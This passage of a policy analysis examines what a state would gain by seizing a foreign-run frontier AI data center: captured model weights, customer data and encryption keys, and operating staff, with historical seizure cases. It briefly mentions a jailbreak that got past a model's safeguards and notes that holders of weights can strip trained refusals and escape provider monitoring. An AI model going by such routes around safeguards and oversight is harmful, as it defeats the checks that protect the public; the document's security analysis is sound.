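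The state could make the advantage last longer by improving the captured model. If the model improved at half the speed of the open-weight frontier, a five-month lead would last ten months. But the state could have used the same engineers and computing to improve an open-weight model, so this work extends the lead only if it improves the captured model more than it would have improved an open one.

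The techniques behind the model would help the state more than the weights would. RAND extended its framework to these "algorithmic insights", or knowledge of how to build better models, and concluded that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread out. This also limits what a state can take from a single building. Whether the state has people who could improve the model without those techniques is a separate question.

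The state could also use the captured model to write training examples for the next open-weight model. Some of the captured model's strengths might then remain available in a newer model after the original became outdated.

### Paid access and the Fable shutdown

With paid access, the provider keeps the model up to date, but the provider or its government can cut the customer off, as happened to customers around the world in June 2026.

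According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

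The directive gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, access returned on July 1, about three weeks after the shutdown.

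The Fable shutdown was a temporary government restriction on two models, and the order didn't single out any country. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the US government's use of export controls to keep foreigners from accessing frontier models.

The direct loss to a government paying for Fable 5 was 19 days of access to one company's best models. In the calculation above, a captured model with a five-month lead is worth about two and a half months of paid access. Even ignoring retaliation, a government would need to expect a much longer cut-off than June's before a seizure looked better than paying for access.

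A seizure during a shutdown would come too late. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone within hours, and it would presumably have stopped any copies on foreign servers too. The state would have to take the weights before the shutdown, when it still had access to the model and so had the least reason to seize them.

The stronger effect of the shutdown may have been political. It led Leicht to write an essay estimating that a frontier AI company outside the United States would cost a coalition of countries $500 billion to build. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposed that middle powers first pool the technology they control, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory, and bargain for access to American models. He admits that the machines alone have given the Netherlands almost no leverage, because the United States can apply pressure in so many other areas. To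 a government that finds both options unrealistic, captured weights look cheap next to $500 billion, but they would help for a few months, while a company of its own could keep producing models.

Unlike paid access, a captured copy would let the state use the model without anyone else being able to monitor or refuse that use. AISI notes that developers of closed models can monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model, and that someone with the weights can often easily remove a model's trained refusals. Any open-weight model offers the same freedom, so the capture would add it only for tasks that open models can't yet do.

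### Weights and accelerators together

One rack can hold a complete copy of a large model, which the state could run in a government data center far from the captured site. The captured accelerators are also useful without the captured weights. The state needs both only if it wants to run a leading model at large scale.

In the opening section's example, the 100-megawatt site is worth $80 million a month to the host state in the first year, or $480 million more than the baseline over the year. If captured weights make the same computing more valuable at first, and this bonus shrinks steadily to zero over the model's lead, then a 20% bonus with a three-month lead adds $24 million, and a 100% bonus with an eight-month lead adds $320 million. These percentages are guesses, but the bonus for ordinary commercial use is probably closer to 20%, which would make the weights worth much less than the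 accelerators.

More computing power can also partly substitute for a better model. On CAISI's hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the problems. If attempts were independent, making three at each problem would raise that to 69% (1 − 0.68³), close to GPT-5.5's 71%. The true figure would be lower because some problems are too hard for the weaker model. The state would also need to tell which attempt worked, which is easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but hard in writing a military plan. Still, a state that captured enough capacity to run several hundred thousand agents could make up part of the gap without the operator's weights.

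Captured weights and machines are most valuable together when the model can do something that an open model could not do in any number of attempts. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. A copy of either model taken that month would have been more valuable than its lead over open models in months suggests, if the state had the machines to run it widely.

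### Could a few months matter lastingly?

Captured weights could have a lasting effect through what the state steals or breaks into before the model goes out of date. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best systems can fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. A state with captured weights would have those abilities during that time, without the provider's safeguards. If it also had enough accelerators, it could attack many organisations at once, before most had finished preparing.

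If Amodei is right that AI may soon build its own successors, the calculation with M months is also badly wrong, because it assumes the copy does not improve.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain from captured weights. Defenders with paid access would have the same model or a newer one, and software companies can fix the flaws it finds, so many of the state's discoveries would stop being useful. Open-weight models can already be used for effective attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A state can do a lot of damage to poorly defended systems without seizing a data center.

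Self-improvement could put the state ahead of countries that have only open models, but not ahead of the operator, which would have the same model and more computing power. Getting ahead of those countries would require a fast restart, because a model with a five-month lead over open models loses a fifth of that lead each month the site is offline.

A lasting gain seems plausible mainly against weak opponents, and only if the state has both a very new model that can do something open models can't and the machines to run it immediately.

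A state that obtained a readable copy of the weights could keep it after returning the building, because a 1.6-terabyte file fits on a single drive and takes about 21 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The state could sell a copy to a country with more accelerators. Publishing the weights would give everyone else the same model and erase the state's lead, so it would have little reason to do so except to hurt the operator.

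## What customer data a seizure would expose

The racks that hold an operator's model may also hold its customers' files, which don't lose their value when someone releases a better model. The amount of customer data a state would find depends mainly on which services ran at the site and how long the provider keeps records, and how much of that data it could read depends on who holds the encryption keys.

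### What providers keep, and for how long

Many companies use OpenAI's models by sending requests from their own software through its API. OpenAI's API documentation describes two kinds of stored data. Logs for catching misuse can contain customers' prompts and the model's replies, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to store in order to work, including uploaded files, saved conversations and data from fine-tuning jobs, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples. OpenAI keeps most of this until the customer deletes it.

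Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets similar periods. Workplace products keep more data. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace holds time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, the "memories" the chatbot has saved about people, and a list of users. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely by default.

| Record | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: cached calculations for a prompt, on the GPU machines | Up to 24 hours |
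| OpenAI: API prompts and replies in misuse logs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: API prompts and replies for Fable and Mythos models | 30 days |
| Either company: files uploaded through the API | Until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date |
| Anthropic: content that its safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: feed of account activity | 6 years |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise data | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit |

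If a company has used a service steadily for three years, a 30-day log holds about 3% of its prompts, while a workspace with no retention limit holds all of them.

In the UAE, a seizure would probably yield less than the table suggests. API customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States must get approval for stricter logging rules, which keep nearly all customer content out of the misuse logs. The promise to store data locally also covers only customer content, so OpenAI may keep account details, billing records and usage statistics in another country. An Emirati government that took the machines might therefore find a company's uploaded documents but not the list of people who used the account.

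Some customers keep the logs themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that puts monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The customer would control the data, but it could still be on Amazon's machines in the same country, or even in the seized building.

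### Which of it a state could read

Cloud companies routinely encrypt the drives that hold customer data. If the provider holds the key, whether the state can read the files depends mainly on where the provider keeps the key, as it does for weights.

OpenAI also lets business customers hold their own master encryption key, according to one of its help articles. OpenAI encrypts a file with a data key, and the customer's key system encrypts that data key with the master key, which never enters OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the file. To open the file, OpenAI's servers send the encrypted data key to the customer's system, which decrypts it and sends it back. A state that removed the drives would get the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, but not the master key needed to decrypt them.

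The servers' memory is less safe because OpenAI keeps unlocked data keys there to save time, rechecking them with the customer every hour. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, a customer who revokes the master key usually cuts off access within an hour. But software enforces that limit, and someone who controls the machines could copy their memory before the keys expire.

Each data key opens only part of the customer's files. OpenAI's FAQ gives the interval between new data keys as an hour in one answer and a day in another. Three years of files would therefore need about 1,100 to 26,000 keys, and only those for recently used files would be in memory.

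A state might get more data by leaving the network connected, because captured servers could keep sending the customer's system requests to unlock older files until the customer or OpenAI cancels the site's permissions. To stop this, someone has to notice the seizure quickly and know which credentials to cancel. Customer-held keys give much less protection to customers inside the host country, because the police can order them to unlock their own files.

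Withdrawing permission doesn't destroy the master key, so a state that had copied the drives could still open them years later if it obtained that key. Deleting every copy of the key would make the drives and any copies of them unreadable, but the customer would lose the files too. OpenAI warns that nobody can recover a workspace by attaching a new key, so a customer without another copy of the files may hesitate to delete it. Deleting the key also does nothing about files that the state has already opened.

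Even with good key management, a prompt is normally readable inside the machine while the model answers it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. If the example site ran about 550,000 agents at once, the lower estimate in the section on accelerators, its memory would hold up to that many conversations in progress. Some would include source code or a password that an agent needed for its task. Cutting the power would erase these conversations from memory.

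### Telenor's customers in Myanmar

Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran a mobile network with about 18 million users in Myanmar when the army took power in February 2021. The fullest public account of what happened to their data is *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), by the Norwegian National Contact Point, which handles complaints about multinational companies. SOMO, a Dutch research group, filed the complaint on behalf of civil society organisations in Myanmar.

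The new government got data by ordering Telenor's staff to hand it over. Telenor received 70 requests for customers' past records in 2019, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021. It met 86% of them in 2019, but after the coup it met every one. The records showed who had called whom and where a phone had been, but not what anyone said. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK put the number of affected customers at about 1,300, or about one in 14,000, and according to a lawsuit at least 1,253 phone numbers were affected.

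Telenor considered deleting its traffic data but decided against it. Its data center was in an area under martial law, and the company believed that employees who deleted anything could face execution. Deletion would have taken so long that the army would probably have noticed before it was finished. Telenor also needed the data to keep the network running.

Telenor considered handing back its licence in Myanmar or switching off its network there, but chose to sell. In July 2021 it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The military government approved the sale on condition that a local partner held the majority, and M1 found one with well-known ties to the army. When the deal closed in March 2022, all the customer data went with the business, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. The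 sale also included equipment for intercepting calls, which Telenor had installed and tested but says it never activated.

Aung Thu, an activist arrested in September 2021, was due for release under an amnesty when police re-arrested him at the prison gate. He received five more years. He is at least one former customer who blames Telenor's data for his imprisonment, telling Reuters that it was the basis for the re-arrest and came up at his trial, according to Claims Journal's *Telenor Sued Over Claims It Exposed Myanmar Customers to Junta Repression* (2026). The Contact Point couldn't confirm a link in individual cases, but thought the records had probably been "part of a puzzle" that helped the authorities find people.

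Telenor faced the legal consequences. In September 2026 Norwegian police raided its headquarters on suspicion of aiding crimes against humanity (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026). Telenor said it had "no real choice" because employees who disobeyed risked prison, torture or death. Days later a court allowed a class action for at least 130 million kroner to proceed (Digi.no, *Myanmar-saken*), and in October Telenor appealed (Cedar News, *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, 2026).

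Telenor's case is good evidence about coercion. An operator can't count on local staff to wipe the drives while soldiers control the area. Staff in another country can delete an encryption key faster and without anyone on site having to act, although the state might still punish local employees for it. The case is weaker evidence of how much data an AI site would hold, because a phone company needs call records to send bills, while an AI provider can answer a request and keep nothing.

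### Records left in Afghanistan

American forces and the Afghan government spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and personal details. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, *The Intercept* reported that they had captured American handheld scanners. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori, writing in *MIT Technology Review* that month, were more worried about databases that Afghan ministries had run, because the scanners gave only limited access to records on secure servers. The payroll system for the army and police held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit.

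Human Rights Watch concluded in *No Forgiveness for People Like You* (2021) that the Taliban had used the former government's employment records to identify people for arrest and execution. There is much less evidence that fingerprints or iris scans led to particular killings, partly because the Taliban could also identify people through informants and local knowledge.

Seizing the hardware was different from obtaining the data, as it would be at an AI site, and a captured device was of little use if the records were elsewhere. But these databases already belonged to the Afghan state, so no foreign operator could withhold a key. They are more useful for understanding what a hostile government can do with a readable list of names than how it would get one.

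### How long the data stays useful

The ministry's records of Afghan recruits' family ties were as useful to the Taliban in 2021 as on the day it made them. Most business data loses its value much sooner. The periods in this table are rough judgments because nobody seems to have measured them.

| Data | Useful for | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access codes | Hours to days | The customer changes them |
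| Technical logs of a service | Days | The operator moves or changes the system |
| Bids, prices and trading plans | Weeks to months | The deal closes or the plan becomes public |
| Source code and designs | Months to a few years | The company replaces the product |
| A government's contingency plans | Often years | Officials learn of the leak and rewrite them |
| Identities, relationships, health, political views | Years to a lifetime | Very little |

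Customer records can stay sensitive after they stop being useful to the data center's operator. A log of which account connected at what time is almost worthless to an engineer after a week, but if names are attached, police can still use it to identify who belonged to an organisation.

Captured accelerators could make old data more useful because the state could search it without many human readers. If the site held ten million documents of 2,000 tokens each, a single rack running at a tenth of the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro would process them all in about 14 hours. The model would make mistakes, so a person would have to check what it flagged. But a state with a readable archive could look for people it had never heard of, whereas Myanmar's government had to ask about particular customers.

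### What the state could already get

The data a seizure would expose should be compared with what the host government could already obtain with an ordinary order. Brookings notes that governments may have the legal power to compel companies to disclose data, and Telenor's staff complied without a seizure. Seizing the data center may therefore give the government almost no additional data on named people inside the country.

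Much of the remaining customer data may be the host state's own, especially if the site mainly serves local ministries and companies, as Stargate UAE might. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that a national oil company that uses AI to plan its trading reveals its production forecasts and hedging strategy, and that a ministry's questions reveal which emergencies it is preparing for. This information would be valuable to a foreign government, but the host state already has it.

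The host might instead seize the site to keep its secrets from the US government, because American courts can demand logs from an American operator wherever the servers are. But a seizure wouldn't retrieve anything the operator had already copied to another country, and the host's ministries could stop new disclosures by using a different service.

The host state would gain most from data it can't legally demand or doesn't know to ask for, such as a neighbouring government's files or a foreign company's research. OpenAI offers data storage in ten regions, so many foreign customers have little reason to keep their files in the UAE. If a host attracted such customers anyway, its site would hold more valuable data, but a seizure would drive them away for years.

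### Restoring service and undoing disclosure

An operator that loses a site can often restore its customers' access from another country. For some API projects, OpenAI lets a customer choose the processing region for each request by changing the web address that the software contacts. Stored files are harder to replace. An operator that promises to keep documents in one country generally can't keep a backup abroad, so a seizure could take all of its copies and leave some customers to rely on their own.

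Restoring service doesn't erase the copies the state has made. Customers can make the copies less valuable by changing passwords or dropping a bid, if the operator can quickly tell them which files were on the site. People can't change the identities or political views recorded in the files, and the redress they can get afterwards is mostly money. The groups that complained about Telenor proposed a $180 million fund, equal to $10 for each former customer, to protect people in Myanmar from digital surveillance. The Contact Point recommended that Telenor help pay for such a fund, but by December 2025 the two sides hadn't agreed on what the fund should do. The class action asks for about €9,000 for each person whose data Telenor handed over.

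## How much operating know-how stays with local staff

A host state that seizes a data center needs people to run it. It loses the engineers who manage the machines from abroad as soon as it or the operator cuts the connection, and some on-site staff will leave in the following weeks.

An AI data center involves three kinds of work, and only the first, running the building, needs people on site. Running the building means keeping the power and cooling on and replacing broken hardware. Running the cluster means deciding which job gets which chips, keeping the network working and serving models to users. Developing models means choosing training data, designing the training run and working out what to change when the results are poor.

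### Running the building

Data centers employ few people after construction ends. Companies told JLARC, the research body of Virginia's legislature, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it employed 325 people across all its data centers in Texas, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

The developers of OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, guaranteed the city 57 jobs. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* gives about 300, and Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700, including a nearby expansion. JLARC's ratio, applied to the campus's four million square feet, gives 800. The campus is planned at about 1.2 gigawatts, so by the 300 and 1,700 figures, a 100-megawatt site probably needs between 25 and 140 people to operate it. The upper figure may be too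 high, because it relies on Oracle's promise and Oracle wants to please the campus's neighbours.

Many of these jobs are quick to learn. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) describes an Oracle programme in which mentors train people inside working data centers, and a 12-week technician course at a university. High-voltage electricians and cooling engineers take much longer to train, but most possible host states already have some because power stations and desalination plants employ them too.

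The UAE has recently moved this work into a local company. Khazna (2026) announced that it had stopped relying on outside vendors to operate its more than 30 data centers and had expanded its own operations team from 20 to over 230 specialists in under a year. That is about eight people per data center, and keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five, so contractors presumably still do much of the routine work. These claims come from the company's own press release. Also, few people anywhere have more than two years' experience with racks as dense as Nvidia's newest.

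Khazna is building the physical part of Stargate UAE. If it also runs the building, most of the building staff would keep the same employer after a seizure.

### Running the cluster

The cluster team is harder to count because cloud companies rarely report it separately from their other staff. CoreWeave's 2025 stock market prospectus reported 881 employees, about 360 megawatts and more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. The example site, with 38,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts, would need about 130 people at CoreWeave's ratio of staff to GPUs, or 245 at its ratio of staff to megawatts. Both estimates include salespeople and programmers, whom a host state could mostly do without.

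These engineers can spread their work over many sites. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company ran more than 850 megawatts in 43 data centers at the end of 2025, an average of about 20 megawatts each. Hiring a separate expert team for each site would make little sense, so a foreign site may have technicians who can replace a network card but nobody who knows why the operator configured the network as it did.

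The host state might recover some of the operating know-how from the operator's software and repair records, unless the operator erased them. It could also turn to a local cloud company. In the UAE that would be Core42, which already rents out AI computing. Its engineers would have relevant experience but would need time to learn another company's system.

### Developing models

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 contributors. DeepSeek did comparable work with a smaller team. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied DeepSeek's research papers in 2025 and found about 200 authors, more than half of whom had never studied or worked outside China. China could keep those skills because it had trained so many of these researchers itself.

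The number of people needed also depends on whether a company is repeating old work or attempting something new. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software it used for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 needed more computing than one cluster could supply, and many separate teams had to combine their work in a short time. In the same recorded conversation, his colleague Alex Paino guessed that five to ten people could retrain a model like GPT-4 with the methods OpenAI had by then.

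A host state that captured a training site with its software intact might repeat an old training run with a small team. It would need far more people to train a better model, and most people with the necessary skills are based at the developer's offices, usually in another country.

### Where a host's specialists come from

Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country. The share is over 50% in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel.

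These percentages show where staff were educated, not their nationality or loyalty. An Emirati with a British degree counts as foreign-educated, and an Indian who graduated in Abu Dhabi counts as locally educated. The percentages also leave out most of the electricians and technicians who run the building.

Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) uses public profiles to track AI professionals by the country of their first degree. In the UAE, the share whose first degree was from India rose from 28.2% in April 2024 to 33.4% in September 2025. After a seizure, Washington could forbid Americans to work at the site, but it would have much less power over Indian engineers. They might still refuse, for example because they hope to work for an American company later.

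The Gulf has been good at attracting AI professionals. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reports Stanford University figures showing that the UAE gained 4.4 for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, more than any other country except Luxembourg, while the United States gained 1.22. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology puts the kingdom's technology workforce at about 426,000, up from 150,000 in 2018, though most of these workers have never worked on a large AI cluster.

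Workers who moved to a country for a job can also leave it. Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, warns that the Gulf's reliance on imported experts exposes its AI industry to "abandonment in times of crisis". The war with Iran is testing that warning, but the Stanford figures for 2025 predate the war. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 194,000 highly skilled arrivals in the UAE and said it was too early to tell how the conflict would affect the numbers.

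Israel benefits from having a larger local workforce. Many of its technology workers have tried to relocate during its recent wars, according to an industry group cited by Just Security, and only local talent has made up for the difficulty of recruiting. Of the countries in these figures, Israel could probably staff a captured site most easily, but it depends heavily on the United States and has little reason to seize one.

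### What local developers have built

The UAE has trained its own models for several years. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research center owned by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon and released it in 2023. Counting each A100 as a third of an H100, those chips had about 1.4% of the example site's computing power. In 2025 TII released Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1, which *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) lists among the UAE's milestones. The largest Falcon-H1 has 34 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

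The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) worked with G42 on K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025. They built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Alibaba had already done the most expensive part of the training. In January 2026 the university released K2 Think V2, based on a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained itself.

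This record is good evidence that the UAE can adapt an open-weight model and train a medium-sized one without help from OpenAI or Oracle. It is weaker evidence that the same teams could run a 38,000-GPU cluster, since Amazon's engineers looked after the machines for Falcon 180B. MBZUAI's model-building institute also has laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley as well as Abu Dhabi, and the staff abroad could leave the project the day after a seizure.

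Falcon 40B and its larger successor, Falcon 180B, each ranked first among open models in 2023 on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chinese models have since passed them by a wide margin, so a host state would probably get better results by downloading a Chinese model and having its own researchers adapt it, which it can already do.

Saudi Arabia plans to train 100,000 specialists by 2030 to enlarge its local workforce, according to Zalayat. Soliman points to KAUST, a Saudi science university, and to Humain's Arabic model, ALLaM. If the programmes work, the state could staff a seized site more easily in 2030 than today. Local researchers would also make it easier to build a domestic site, so the state could do more without a seizure too.

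### What instructions leave out

Khazna says it has written more than 5,000 operating documents, but it evidently doesn't expect people to learn the job from them alone. It lets only staff with the right training and assessments do critical tasks, and in February 2026 it launched a graduate programme to prepare new operators (w.media's *Khazna launches DC skills development graduate program* (2026)).

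The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied a more extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by working with others and can't fully write down. American weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs predicted explosions imperfectly, and that knowing how far to trust a prediction took years of experience with tests.

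MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that built the bomb later. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but Britain still took more than five years to get from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. The Soviet Union had a stolen description of the American plutonium bomb but tested its copy four years after the Americans tested theirs. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that these countries had to reinvent part of the work, and that the skill could disappear if designers stopped testing and training successors. But both countries also had to produce plutonium, which accounts for much of the delay.

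Data center engineers also rely on tacit knowledge, for example when deciding which of forty simultaneous alarms points to the real fault. But thousands of people at dozens of companies have this skill, and a government can offer some of them jobs. Bomb designers are much harder to hire. The people who train frontier models fall somewhere in between. They are harder to hire than data center engineers because there are few of them and most work for a handful of companies that pay them extremely well to stay.

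### How far AI assistants replace experience

An AI assistant can pass on some tacit knowledge if it learns from records of skilled people at work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including what the best agents did differently. Agents who used it resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents resolved 34% more. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

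The repair tickets and chat logs at a captured site could show which faults the operator's engineers found and how they fixed them. If the state can read those files, an open-weight model could search them for faults similar to a new one and suggest what the departed engineers would have done. Many of the operator's fixes will have gone into software rather than tickets, but the model can read software too.

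AI models have been less successful at helping people with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and today's would probably help more, but technicians would still have to carry out unfamiliar physical tasks, such as draining a coolant loop, themselves.

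AI assistants should help the cluster team most, since its work consists largely of reading logs and writing code. Amodei has said that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which suggests it can take over much of the team's work. If the captured site is not running, the state needs a working model on other computers, which is easy for a government that already owns a few modern racks.

An open-weight model can supply the model-development methods that companies and universities have published, but not the operator's unpublished ones. It could help the state rediscover some of those through experiments on the captured chips, though the state could do the same on chips it had bought.

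### Staff who left and staff who had no choice

Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, including its refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The last British staff left that October. Although the British had held most of the senior posts, Iranian staff kept part of the refinery running to supply the home market. The company had employed Iranians there for decades and had opened a technical institute in Abadan in 1939, so many of the necessary skills were already local. Iran's oil production still fell from over 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952, mainly because Britain threatened legal action against buyers. With so few customers, Iran never tested whether its staff could run the refinery at full capacity.

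In October 1946 the Soviet Union forced more than 2,000 German specialists and their families onto trains to Soviet factories and research institutes. Rocket engineers under Helmut Gröttrup helped launch captured V-2 missiles in 1947, and the Soviets flew their own copy the next year. Soviet officials then kept the Germans away from their most secret work and sent most of the rocket group home by the end of 1953. Another group, under the Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner, contributed to the turboprop engine that still powers Russia's Tu-95 bomber. Specialists clearly could pass on skills under compulsion, but the Soviet Union had strong engineers of its own and several years for them to learn from the Germans.

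A host state would have much less time, because its accelerators would earn about half of their three-year income in the first year. Compelled engineers would also be hard to supervise. Meta's Llama 3 cluster was interrupted about every three hours even though its staff were trying to keep it running. An engineer who deliberately caused a few more interruptions could blame a bad cable, and a state without its own experts would struggle to prove sabotage. Threatening one engineer would also give the other foreign staff a reason to leave.

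If the site needed 240 people in all and the state paid each of them $500,000 a year to stay, the bill would be $120 million. That is about 6% of the example site's first-year income in the best case above, but 60% in the worst. Local employees may stay without a bonus, as most did with local management at Arm China and at Nexperia's Chinese factory.

### The first weeks

The table shows how many posts the state could fill if all 240 people worked in the country. At five people per round-the-clock post, a full staff covers 48 posts. The table counts everyone educated locally as staying and, as a rough guess, applies the shares for AI specialists to the whole workforce.

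| Host | Educated locally | Posts filled if half of the others leave | Posts filled if nine in ten of the others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 15% | 27 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 50% | 36 | 26 |
| Israel | 90% | 45 | 43 |

With 11 posts, the state might keep the cooling and power running, shut down most of the racks, and serve an open-weight model from the rest, since inference doesn't need the whole cluster at once. Khazna's expansion suggests that restaffing a building team takes up to a year, and the state would be recruiting just as foreigners had started to leave the country.

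Local staff who stay bring what they learned from the operator before the seizure. They would have kept that experience under the contract too, so it does not count as a gain from seizing the data center. A seizure also ends their training, because the operator's experts no longer work beside them.

Skills in running the building's power and cooling last longest, because pumps and electrical transformers change slowly, and a host like the UAE already has people with these skills or can hire them. Skills in running the computing cluster stay useful for a few years but go out of date as Nvidia changes its hardware, and a state under embargo can't practise on the new machines. Staff at a site that only serves models mostly don't learn how to train frontier models, and local developers keep what they know with or without a seizure.

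The state would gain new know-how only by running the site itself. Engineers who had kept thousands of captured GPUs working for two years, with few spares and no help from the operator, would know things they would not have learned under any contract. That experience would be most useful to a state that could later obtain new chips and build its own site.

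## What states kept after earlier seizures of technology companies

There is no public record of any state seizing a foreign-operated frontier AI data center by December 2026. Iran damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf but never occupied them. The closest cases are seizures of other technology businesses. Each can be assessed by comparing who held the equipment, the designs and software, the data and the staff on the first day of the seizure with who held them a year later.

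Russia has come closest to claiming data centers themselves. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit sites belonging to three Russian companies, Yandex, Sber and VK. On November 2 President Vladimir Putin gave owners of private data centers ten days to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). Owners must provide the reserved capacity within 24 hours of a request from a government subcommittee, which caps the price. A second decree, published on December 7, lets the federal property agency take over all the assets of a company that doesn't comply. Owners would keep their title but lose control indefinitely, according to ma.hu's *Állami irányítás alá vonhatja Putyin a magántulajdonban lévő adatközpontokat* (2026), which relays a report in The Moscow Times.

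Such a takeover would count as a seizure if the operator were foreign, but the power is too new for anyone to know how the agency would run a site. Russia began with a milder measure, under which the state gets working computers and the operator continues to run them.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and household electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the ministry worried that the chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and product assets to a foreign entity, and that Europe could lose access to the chips in an emergency.

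The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions, according to the Associated Press' *Dutch government intervenes in Chinese-owned Nexperia over 'serious governance shortcomings'* (2025). It didn't give him possession of any machines. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, separately suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Members of Nexperia's own board had requested these measures. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of a later ruling, stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of votes.

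The Dutch intervened in Nexperia without trying to acquire a factory. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) cites court papers in which American officials warned that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed.

The Nexperia case is a weak example of a state taking over a foreign company. Its aftermath is more useful, because the company split into two halves that each lacked something the other had. Nexperia's plants in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, discs of silicon that carry many unfinished chips. Other plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. The plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70% of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

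The Chinese managers soon stopped following orders from headquarters in Nijmegen. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accuses them of refusing to pay for wafers, misappropriating the company seals, and telling customers to pay into new bank accounts. The Chinese government meanwhile restricted exports from Nexperia's sites in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025) reports that headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October because of the unpaid bills.

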